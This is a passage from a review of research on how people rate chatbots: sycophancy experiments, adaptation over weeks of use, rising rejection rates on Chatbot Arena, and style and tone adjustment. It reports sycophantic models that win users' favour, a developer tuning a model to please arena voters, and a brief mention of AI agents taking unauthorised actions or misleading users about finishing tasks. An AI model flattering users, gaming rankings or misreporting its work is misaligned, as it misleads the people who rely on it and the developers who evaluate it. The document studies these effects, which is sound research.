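People using the sycophantic version felt better understood from the start than those using the neutral one. This feeling grew over the three weeks with both versions, but only slightly with the neutral one. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the growth cannot have come from it learning about the user. Participants also consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful and felt better after talking to it. These other reactions stayed level or declined slightly, so only the feeling of being understood supports the claim that agreement becomes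 more appealing over time. More broadly, the sycophantic version kept its advantage throughout the three weeks.

By the end, users of the sycophantic version felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 among users of the neutral version. Users of the sycophantic version were also somewhat less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points versus 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. This suggests that they had come to judge friends and family against the chatbot. Statistical analysis supported that interpretation, but the researchers measured the two feelings and did not vary them separately.

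A fresh panel would not have corrected for the appeal of agreement. In another of the studies, 500 people described a personal situation and then discussed it for three turns with each of the three versions, labeled Model A, Model B and Model C. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. The order of the models made no difference. If the remaining votes had been split evenly, the sycophantic version would have been 2.4 times as popular as each rival, equivalent to winning about 71% of head-to-head comparisons under a Bradley-Terry model.

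When explaining their choice, people who picked the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often cited objectivity. In a study of single conversations with 391 other participants, the sycophantic version likewise provided more emotional support and reassurance than the neutral one but had no detectable advantage in information and practical advice.

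These judges had not used the test models before and did not know which was which, so they met both of the usual conditions for impartiality. Even so, they favoured agreement after three turns, much as trial users had favoured the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. In the earlier equation, this preference belongs largely to style pull S, which remains even with fresh raters and blinding.

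### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

A further experiment shows that the effect of repeated use also depends on what people use a chatbot for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both a chatbot and a human.

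The share who named a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who named a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Almost all of this came from people whose conversations could turn personal:

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
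| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

All three groups used the same model, so having it in their daily lives was not enough to change this preference. Two people who have used the same version for the same length of time may therefore have adapted to it quite differently, and a developer who sorts users only by months of use will miss the difference.

Before the month started, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen AI, a wide gap if random assignment produced three groups of about 330 people. Exclusions may have contributed to the gap, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained after the researchers removed those who missed surveys or daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found a larger shift in the personal and open groups. But the results describe people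 who kept up a daily habit, and those who disliked the conversations were more likely to be missing from the data.

The team also examined which features of the conversations were associated with the change. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards, with the odds almost doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation. This fits the findings about sycophancy, but people who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more and so received more validation. Validating someone's feelings is also sometimes warranted, and then it is not sycophancy.

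Shi and colleagues ran two shorter experiments that bear on how long raters remain fresh. Participants said whether they would prefer to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift occurred even among people who had originally wanted a human. Kirk and colleagues found that a single session had no lasting effect on the wish for AI companionship, so such early shifts may fade unless people keep using the product.

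The same experiments show that a judge's wishes can affect a rating even when the answers are equally good. Participants rated the AI's empathy above a stranger's only if they had asked for an AI. Yet a language model gave the AI's replies similar empathy scores whether or not the recipient had wanted an AI. This complicates the use of panels that assign models at random, because customers have chosen the product and may respond more warmly to the same reply than a recruit who never wanted to talk to a chatbot.

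### When the appeal fades and when it lasts

The experiments agree that people take quickly to warmth and agreement, but they differ on what happens next.

| Study | Comparison | Short acquaintance | Repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold models | Warm models lead by 11 points on engagingness | The lead falls to 4 points by session 20 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging models | 54.6% choose the sycophantic one | Its users feel increasingly understood over 12 sessions |
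| Shi and colleagues | AI and human partners | 70.1% would choose AI after talking to one, 45.5% after talking to a stranger | The share choosing AI rises by 11.6 points with personal topics and falls by 1.2 with non-personal ones |

Adaptation therefore does not change ratings in a single direction that a developer could correct for. If the new version is warmer than the old one, a fresh panel will probably overestimate how much people will enjoy it after a month. If the new version is more sycophantic, the panel will favour it and regular users may go on favouring it. That agreement would give the developer false confidence, because both groups would favour the version for its sycophancy.

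The contrast between warmth and agreement is less clear than the table suggests, because steering Llama towards warmth also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, a slightly wider range of settings than the month-long experiment used. Participants with a warm model had therefore also received more agreement, yet their enjoyment still declined. The results also conflict on whether participants felt understood. Those in the study by Kirk and colleagues felt less connected to and understood by their model as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with warmer models, whereas those in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood.

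Several differences could explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone constant, while a warm Llama talked about its own supposed feelings and experiences, which may have come to seem hollow with repetition. Half of the British participants were debating policy with a model that argued for a fixed side, and feeling understood matters less in a debate than in a conversation about a friendship. The models and questions also differed. An experiment that varied warmth and agreement independently, with the same people and topics, would show which explanation is right. Until then, the finding that agreement keeps its appeal is more tentative than the finding that warmth loses its appeal.

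The wording of developers' questions may matter as much as their choice of raters. Questions about enjoyment or the wish to continue favoured warm and sycophantic models, but the usefulness of advice did not distinguish those who chose the sycophantic one. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings showed no real advantage for warmth on any timescale. Asking a fresh panel about pleasantness and usefulness separately could therefore reveal when raters prefer a version only for its manner. Separate questions would not fully solve the problem, because users of the sycophantic model in the three-week study did rate their conversations as more helpful. They had no other model to compare it with, and may have taken feeling better as a sign that it had helped.

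### Ratings of one model and choices between two

Almost all the evidence on repeated use comes from people who rated a single assigned model. The fall from 11 points to 4 doesn't show which version experienced users would pick if they had both, which is what a developer choosing between versions wants to know.

The adaptation-level formula, k(x − A), shows why. Suppose warmth makes a model 11 points more engaging. If a month with a warm model raises its users' reference level A by 3.5 points, and a month with a cold one lowers its users' by the same amount, the gap between the two groups' ratings shrinks to 4. But anyone who then tried both models side by side would still rate the warm one 11 points higher, since they would judge both from the same reference level. Alternatively, people may have become less sensitive to warmth, with k falling to 4/11 of its original value. The gap would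 then be 4 points both between the two groups and in a side-by-side trial.

Both accounts fit the observed pattern: warm models lost approval and cold ones gained it. A general rise in standards does not fit, because it would have lowered ratings of both. Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by having participants try an unlabeled warm model and an unlabeled cold one at the end of the month and choose between them. Kirk and colleagues used a similar format in their preliminary study, where people talked to four models at once and ranked them, but those people were new to the models. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked only new users to choose between models.

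A choice at the end would still leave out much of what long-term users know. Nobody in these experiments had months of saved prompts or a job that depended on the model. Participants were paid to come back, mostly for short conversations on topics the researchers supplied. The results are therefore mainly evidence about changes in taste and attachment, and very little about fit. They may also understate attachment among people who seek out a chatbot for company, as some devoted users of GPT-4o did.

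The experiments' duration is another limit. If the trend Kirk and colleagues observed continued linearly, the advantage of warm models would disappear at about the 32nd session, and cold models would lead after that. The advantage could just as well level off at 4 points. Many customers have had more than 32 conversations by the time a developer asks them to judge a new version, so they judge it at a stage of use that neither the four-week nor the three-week experiment reached.

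## Rising standards among newcomers and regulars on Chatbot Arena

Those experiments lasted a month at most, and returning participants rated only the one model researchers had assigned them. Chatbot Arena has a longer record of votes, in which people chose between two models or rejected both. Chen and colleagues studied its votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to find out whether judges had become harder to please and whether newcomers were more lenient than people who had been voting for a while.

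### Votes on models that never changed

A rising rejection rate can mean that the models have got worse or that the voters want more. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues kept only models that had stayed the same. They included 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, whose names always refer to the same model, and 73 open-weight models, whose developers had released a single set of files. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that a vendor can quietly point to a newer model. This left 1,260,967 blinded votes, about 70% of those cast in the period, on 2,231 pairs of "frozen" models.

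The main outcome was the "both are bad" vote. In the researchers' threshold model, a voter casts it when neither answer meets their standard, r. If the models and questions stay the same, more of these votes imply that voters either have a higher r or examine the answers more closely.

A simple monthly average would still mislead, because the mix of pairs on the site keeps changing. Suppose voters reject both answers from a weak pair 30% of the time in January and 34% in March, while for a strong pair the rate rises from 10% to 14%. If the weak pair supplies 80% of the votes in January but only 20% in March, the overall rate falls from 26% to 18%, although voters have become harsher on both pairs. Chen and colleagues avoided this with a regression that has pair fixed effects:

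P(both bad) = α_p + β × months

Here α_p is a constant for each pair p that accounts for how often that pair usually disappoints people. β is the average monthly change within pairs, which is 2 percentage points in the example.

### How much harsher voters became

On the real data, the rejection rate for the same pairs rose by an estimated 1.71 points a month (β) and averaged 17.1%. Allowing for weekly swings that affect all pairs at once, the uncertainty range for β is about 1.4 to 2.1 points. The estimate mostly describes 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast. In separate monthly estimates, the rejection rate for the same pairs was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. That averages about 1.2 points a month over the whole period, less than the regression estimate of 1.71.

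The rise is also visible without a regression. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and February to August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, although the later votes came on average only 5.3 months after the earlier ones. Some pairs included small open models, while others matched models that were among the best available in 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0.

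Meanwhile, the average rating of models on the site rose by 245 Elo points, enough for a typical model of August 2024 to score about 78% against one of May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. That share alone therefore shows neither the models' progress nor the voters' rising demands.

### Harder questions, altered models and a changing site

Frozen models can get harsher votes for reasons other than higher standards. People may ask harder questions, a vendor may run the same model with different hidden instructions, the site's design may change, or different people may vote. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by repeating the estimate on a narrower set of votes or with extra controls.

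| Possible cause | Votes or comparison used | Monthly rise in rejections (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder questions | Controls for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder questions | Only easy, single-turn questions in English | 1.30 |
| Altered models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Altered models | Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
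| Site changes | Only within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Site changes | Only within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Each voter compared with themselves | 1.90 |
| Different voters | All voters except the most active 1% | 1.65 |

The rise appears in all 28 versions of the team's estimate, which varied the questions, models, site and weighting. Its size varied, with a low of 0.97 points a month. A developer who wants a cautious figure for this period could use 1 point a month.

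Harder questions are the least settled of these explanations, because the public log contains labels such as "code" but not the questions themselves. The labels and other recorded features of each conversation explain only 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, so unrecorded changes in the questions could still affect the trend. Chen and colleagues calculated that, if these changes distorted the trend in proportion to the recorded features, a complete description of the questions would have to explain 23% of the variation before the trend vanished, about twelve times what the recorded features explain. Questions are therefore unlikely to account for the whole rise, but they could account for part of it.

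According to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, about three quarters of each day's questions differ clearly from those of any earlier day, but repeats become more common when a new model appears and visitors try to catch it out. In the week of 8 August 2024, after an update to GPT-4o, many visitors asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which most models of the time were known to get wrong. Chen and colleagues found that daily votes increased that week from about 5,800 to 7,500, and that rejections of frozen pairs rose by 8.7 points. Excluding that week lowers the trend only slightly, to 1.56 points a month. But their data end on 14 August, so the surge covers about half of that month's data, and the 17.8-point figure for August probably overstates the change in standards.

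Changes in how vendors ran the models could also have contributed. The team checked 40 models, and only eight gave answers of stable length. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month even though its files were fixed. The lower figure of 1.16 for pairs of stable models may mean that such changes added to the rise elsewhere, or only that these pairs appeared in different months and attracted different questions. Changes to the voting page are a less likely cause, because the rejection rate shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, around both major changes and arbitrary comparison dates.

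### New to the site, but not to AI

Individual voters became less lenient over time, so the change was not only in who was voting. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month and found that their rejection rate rose by 1.90 points a month. A smaller group of 1,292 voters judged the same pair twice, more than a month apart, and rejected it more often the second time, an increase equivalent to 2.30 points a month.

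Newcomers also became harsher. By August 2024, a voter's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair of models in May 2023. Experience on the site mattered much less. Among votes cast in the same month, those from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad."

These figures suggest that a developer gains little by recruiting new people to recover an old standard. First votes became harsher by 1.25 points a month, so replacing regulars with first-time voters would undo about two months of rising standards, and the newcomers would still be far harsher than those of a year earlier. Even the 2.56-point difference may not come from experience, since people who vote ten times may have been more critical from the start.

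Newcomers probably arrived with higher standards because they had already used AI elsewhere, as adaptation-level theory would predict. But nobody recorded what other AI the voters used, so this explanation is an inference. Later arrivals may also have differed from the enthusiasts who found the site in its first weeks.

Suppose a developer shows its current version to a new group of strangers every six months. The January group rejects 15% of the replies, and the July group rejects 18% of the replies from an updated version. If standards rose as fast as they did among first-time arena voters, the July group would have rejected about 22.5% of the old version's replies, so the update is probably better despite its higher rejection rate. In that case, neither group was attached to a version, but the July group arrived with higher standards.

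The log identifies people only by network address, so some recorded first votes come from returning regulars. This would make newcomers seem harsher than they are, but probably not by much. Even if every "first" vote in August 2024 came from a returning regular and none did in May 2023, the measured gap of 2.56 points between regulars and others would account for less than a quarter of the 11.6-point rise. The true gap may be somewhat larger, since misclassified regulars shrink the measured one. The opposite error affects the results for individual voters, because people who share an office or university connection can look like one person who has changed their mind.

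The study's regulars also differ from habituated users. Someone who has voted a hundred times on Chatbot Arena has seen a hundred pairs of models chosen by the site, and has built no routine around any of them. The study therefore measures how general experience with AI raises standards. It contains little evidence about attachment to one product, which is the main reason to prefer a fresh panel.

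Voters' standards do not seem to jump after one impressive answer. Chen and colleagues tested whether voters judged a pair more harshly when the site had happened to show them a stronger model in their previous vote, and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. The arrival of a new top model did not reliably change verdicts either. Rejections of frozen pairs rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared in May 2024 but fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared that April. A single strong example at the start of a session is therefore unlikely to make a panel harsher, and a weak one is unlikely to make it lenient again.

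That leaves slow exposure to better AI as a plausible cause. It is hard to confirm from the votes because average model quality on the site rose almost in a straight line, alongside other things that grew month by month, such as press coverage and the number of people using AI at work. The researchers propose an experiment to settle the question. Some people would work with a strong model and others with a weak one, and then everyone would judge the same saved answers. Including answers with known faults would show whether people had raised their standards or were reading more carefully.

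### Why choices between two answers held steadier

While rejections rose, votes for one answer fell by 1.62 percentage points a month and ties hardly changed. When voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often as before. Its share of these decisive votes averaged 66.7% across pairs whose ratings differed by at least 20 points, and the trend in that share in 2024 was 0.00 percentage points a month. The margin of error allows a change of at most 1.9 percentage points in either direction over seven months, while rejections rose by about 14. The steady share implies that users still distinguished better answers from worse ones, contrary to *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, which said they had stopped doing so.

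The threshold model helps to explain why a rising standard can leave choices alone. Let models A and B have strengths a and b, and suppose the quality that a voter perceives is the model's strength plus a random error. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the errors have a particular bell-like shape with a longer upper tail, known as the Gumbel distribution. Leaving ties aside, the chance that both answers fall short of the standard r is

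P(both rejected) = exp(−exp(a − r) − exp(b − r))

which rises with r. But when at least one answer is good enough, the chance that A wins is still the Bradley-Terry probability, which depends only on the gap a − b and not on r. A higher standard removes wins from both models in the same proportion. Under other assumptions about the errors, the winner's share could move a little, so the flat trend in 2024 is a finding about real voters and did not have to come out that way.

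In an invented example with realistic numbers, 1,000 people each compare answers from the same two models. At first, 155 reject both answers, 190 declare a tie and 655 pick a winner. If the stronger model takes two thirds of these decisive votes, it wins by 437 to 218. Later, another 1,000 people reject both answers 233 times and again declare 190 ties. The stronger model now wins by 385 to 192. It gets 52 fewer votes, but its share of decisive votes is still two thirds.

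Relative verdicts lose some of this protection when an analyst treats a double rejection as a tie. Chen and colleagues did so in their main ratings, giving each model half a win. In the example, the stronger model's score then drops from 60.9% to 59.6%, and its lead shrinks from 77 Elo points to 68, even though raters' preferences between the answers haven't changed. The researchers also calculated ratings without ties of either kind, and the two sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly. Counting double rejections as ties is therefore harmless for ranking models, but a developer comparing the size of a lead across years should leave double rejections out.

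The evidence for 2023 is less clear. In the first months, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below it. Few people voted in the early months and the site had few models, so the fall could reflect a handful of unusual pairs. A pooled share can also hide changes that cancel out, such as one model gaining favour while another loses it. Even so, rising standards affected relative verdicts much less than absolute ones.

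### Correcting the drift with frozen reference pairs

Sometimes a developer needs an absolute verdict, because the better of two versions may still be too poor to release. Chen and colleagues tested a way to make such verdicts comparable over time, using a reference set of models that never change. If people reject the reference models more often this month than last, something other than the models has changed, and the developer can subtract the increase from its own product's rejection rate.

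The team tried this on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For each model, they used all the frozen pairs that did not include it to estimate how much rejections changed each month. They then subtracted those changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

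Suppose users reject 14% of a product's replies in January and 20% in July, while rejections of a reference set rise from 16% to 21%. Five points of the product's six-point increase match the general shift, so only one point needs an explanation specific to the product.

The correction removes any influence that affects all models alike, including harder questions, so it is useful even when nobody knows why verdicts have changed. For the same reason, its success cannot prove that rising standards were the cause. The correction would fail if people's expectations rose faster for the product than for the reference models, for example because the product's users work on more demanding tasks.

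A stricter reference would use saved questions with saved answers, so that neither the task nor the model could change. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking judges every time which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They advise keeping the uncorrected rejection rate. If people now need more from an assistant, a reply that would have pleased them two years ago no longer serves them, and the uncorrected rate reflects that. The corrected rate measures whether the product itself has improved.

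Arena already uses a fixed model to keep its leaderboard's scale stable from month to month. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) explains that the site fixes the score of mixtral-8x7b, an old open model, at 1,114 points and calculates every other score relative to it. This does not correct absolute verdicts, because the scores come from comparisons between models and don't measure whether voters found either answer good enough.

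### Arena votes since August 2024

The rejection rate on Arena eventually fell. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), a member of Arena's staff, tracked "both are bad" votes in contests among the top 25 models. The rate was roughly 17% to 20% before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It then fell to about 12% and later to about 9%. On expert questions about software, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

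These numbers are consistent with the earlier finding, because the models in the top 25 kept changing. A falling rejection rate means that answers improved relative to users' standards, which may have kept rising, levelled off or even slipped. But the figures weaken any forecast based on 2023 and 2024, when better models and higher standards roughly cancelled out across the site. Gostev thinks that people's expectations and questions both changed over the years, and attributes some temporary increases in rejections to this.

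Changes in the questions make the later rates hard to interpret. LMArena found a substantial increase in hard and coding questions in votes from April to July 2025. Some of the increase in hard questions may be artificial, because the site had also switched to a new labelling model that recognised 60% of the hard questions in a test set, up from 49% with the old one. From late May 2025, visitors could also continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting, and Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first. A change in the test's format can evidently affect how models compare with each other, even if a rise in voters' standards does not.

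Nobody appears to have repeated the frozen-pair analysis on these newer votes. Arena released 140,000 conversations from that period, including the models' names and the double rejections, so a researcher could compare verdicts on unchanged pairs over about three months. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the release does not identify voters, so researchers cannot follow individuals.

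Moondra and colleagues studied relative verdicts in about 89,000 votes from the release, leaving out votes that rejected both answers. They argue that a single worldwide ranking is largely misleading, partly because nearly two thirds of decisive votes cancel out, with one person preferring A to B and another B to A. That alone is weak evidence of conflicting tastes. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes, the other third cancels an equal number of its wins, so two thirds of all votes cancel. This can happen even if every voter has the same tastes and the answers merely vary in quality. Their comparison of languages is more informative. Votes in the same language or language family agreed with one another far more than votes grouped at random, by hour or by task. When they ranked models separately for each language family, the five top-ranked models moved by between 5 and 14 places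 on average, and Grok-4 came last of 52 among users of Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Small language groups give noisy rankings, so the exact places mean little. Even so, a developer whose panel has more Arabic speakers this year than last could see the preferred version change although nobody's standards or tastes have changed.

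## What crowds and expert panels reward and overlook

A ranking also depends on what voters notice and enjoy in an answer. In August 2024 the small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although people's everyday experience suggested Claude was better. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, traces part of this discrepancy to the length and formatting of the answers.

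### Adjusting for length and formatting

Style control starts from the Bradley-Terry gap between two models' strengths, a − b, and adds a term for each measurable difference between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

The four z values are differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference sways voters. A computer estimates the strengths and γ values together from the same votes, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that the formula attributes to style.

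For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their sum:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Twenty extra tokens therefore produce a difference of 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. The group then rescales the differences to make the γ values comparable.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient (γ) of 0.249. One rescaled unit of extra length added about 43 Elo points, which raises a 50% win rate to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists.

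The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, even though length matters more across all votes. Formatting may therefore be important when a developer's two versions differ mainly in formatting, despite its small average effect.

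With two versions, the method works only if the difference in length varies from question to question. If the new version's answers are always 40% longer, the regression cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for something else about the new version. This is less of a problem in an arena, because it has many models and the same pair may differ greatly in length on one question and hardly at all on the next.

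Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS points out that a model that reasons step by step may write longer answers and get more of them right. If a new version won 56% of blinded votes with answers one rescaled unit longer than the old version's, style control would score the contest as a tie. That would be correct if the extra length were padding, but it would hide a real improvement if the extra length were an explanation that people needed. In the earlier equation, style control is meant to remove S but may also remove some of V. A randomised trial that varied the length of otherwise similar answers would help to separate S from V, and LMSYS said that it hoped to run such trials.

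Until someone does, it makes sense to look at rankings both with and without style control. Arena publishes both for text, vision, search and documents. The right adjustment also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site made the ordinary formula the default for search in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Scale AI adjusts its ranking for loading time as well as length and formatting, since people may favour the model that answers first.

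### Tone, confidence and agreement

Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. In April 2025, LMArena extended it to tone. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, it used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena thinks is because visitors ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

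These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because the more cheerful models may also be more capable or write longer answers. In a regression that controlled for the models and other style features, length had a coefficient of 0.238, while the coefficients for tone were all between -0.043 and 0.043. The number of emojis made almost no difference. Still, adjusting for style and tone together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their expressive manner, and raised the rank of the more subdued Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

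In data LMArena collected between April and July 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better in later rounds of a conversation than in the first. About 70% of votes came from first rounds, so the ranking mostly reflected opening exchanges. Readers may mind a plain manner less once they are absorbed in the subject. But in later rounds each model also had to continue a conversation that other models had begun, and Claude may have been good at that.

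Measuring tone does not reveal sycophancy. LMArena told the model that labelled chatbots' tone to ignore the user's messages, but whether "you were right to end the friendship" is flattery or fair comment depends on what the user has described. Ibrahim and colleagues found that fresh raters favoured a sycophantic model. They had given all their models the same instructions about tone, so adjusting for tone would probably not have removed that preference.

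Confidence is just as hard to adjust for. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which human feedback underweighted factual errors and favoured assertive answers. An analyst could label answers as confident or hesitant and add the label to the regression. But a confident answer that is correct deserves its votes, so the analyst would also have to check the facts, which the voters may not have done.

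### A model tuned for the arena

A developer that knows what voters like can build a version to please them. In April 2025 Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the arena, a different version from the Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the arena operators' response that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the arena and changed their rules.

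Visitors did prefer the answers they saw, but their votes gave little information about the model that other people would use. The experimental version fell after the adjustment for style and tone, which suggests that it owed part of its success to them.

A developer can get a similar advantage without deliberate tuning by testing many variants in private and releasing the one with the highest score. That variant may have scored highest by luck or because it suited the raters' taste. Petrova and colleagues list undisclosed private testing among the practices that can distort rankings regardless of a model's quality.

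A score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 Elo points. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, luck alone will make the highest score too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 17 points. Scoring the winner again using only new votes would remove this advantage.

The effect of voters' taste is more persistent. If the ten variants really differ in length or warmth, the highest scorer is probably the one whose manner best suits arena voters. New votes from the same crowd would then confirm the result, even if the developer's customers would have preferred another variant.

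Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Each variant collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it, and Arena reports the results privately to the developer. Arena also shares conversation data to help developers improve their models. When a developer releases a model it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive to correct for luck in the earlier votes.

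The policy also addresses what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it differs. But the policy doesn't stop a developer from tuning the public model itself to suit arena voters. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, even let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) for public models on the site. The current version no longer mentions this.

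Voters' tastes now also influence automated rankings. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that in July 2026 the site began to rank models with reward models, programs that use millions of past votes to score answers. These programs probably pick up the voters' style bias along with their better judgements. In October 2026 Arena added an index of problems that people may miss when comparing answers, such as AI agents taking unauthorised actions or misleading users about whether they have finished a task.

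### Close contests and discarded votes

A few votes can decide the order of two closely matched models. If one version beats another by 507 votes to 493, it leads by about 5 Elo points, and removing 15 of its votes, or 1.5% of the total, would put the other version ahead.

Routine data cleaning removes far more votes than this. In July 2025 Arena reported that limiting the number of near-identical questions discarded about 10% of votes. Another filter removed just under 4% by targeting conversations in which visitors tried to find out which model they were talking to. Two months later the site also began to exclude people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters are sensible, but a developer whose preferred version wins only under one choice of filters should treat the result as a tie.

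Arena has also had to decide which influences on a vote count as bias. In May 2026, when it began to include votes from the middle of ordinary chats, it found that people favoured the answer on the left and that a model had an advantage when earlier replies in the chat came from the same company's models. Arena added a term for each effect to its formula, much as it does for length.

Both corrections suit a ranking of rival companies' models. But a developer replacing its own old version might want to keep the second effect, because many subscribers will continue conversations they began with the old version. A new version that picks up those conversations smoothly is better for them.

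### Age, language and individual taste

In the large paid panel of Petrova and colleagues, the ranking of 28 models depended on who took part. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

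To separate overlapping traits, the researchers gave each model a general strength θ and an adjustment for each trait of the person judging it. If u_A is the sum of model A's adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics, then

advantage of A over B = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The researchers then weighted the adjustments by each group's population share in the American and British censuses, a method called post-stratification.

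This weighting can change which version wins. In an invented example, 60% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer a new version. A panel that is 70% young would favour it by 55.5% to 44.5%. If only 30% of the product's customers are young, weighting the panel to match them lowers the new version's share to 49.5%, and the old version wins narrowly. A developer should therefore weight the panel to match its own customers, who may be very different from the census population. Weighting cannot make up for experience that nobody on the panel has, such as a year of work with the old version.

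The panel's choice of topics also limits what it can reveal, because when both models handle an easy request well, people have little to compare except the models' manner. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance, and rated 92.6% as having achieved their purpose.

The rate of ties supports this. Participants could declare a tie on each quality as well as overall. Among those aged 18 to 34, 32% of comparisons ended in a tie on task performance and reasoning, but only 9.7% ended in an overall tie. So in at least 22% of comparisons, they chose an overall winner despite seeing no difference in how well the models did the task. For participants aged 55 and over, the figure is at least 26%. Some of these choices may have rested on useful qualities such as clarity, but others must have rested on tone or personality.

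Trust, ethics and safety produced the most ties, at 65% across the whole panel. Petrova and colleagues suggest either that the models were similar in this respect or that ordinary conversations rarely tested it. A developer that wants to know which version gives safer advice about medicines would have to ask panel members to discuss medicines.

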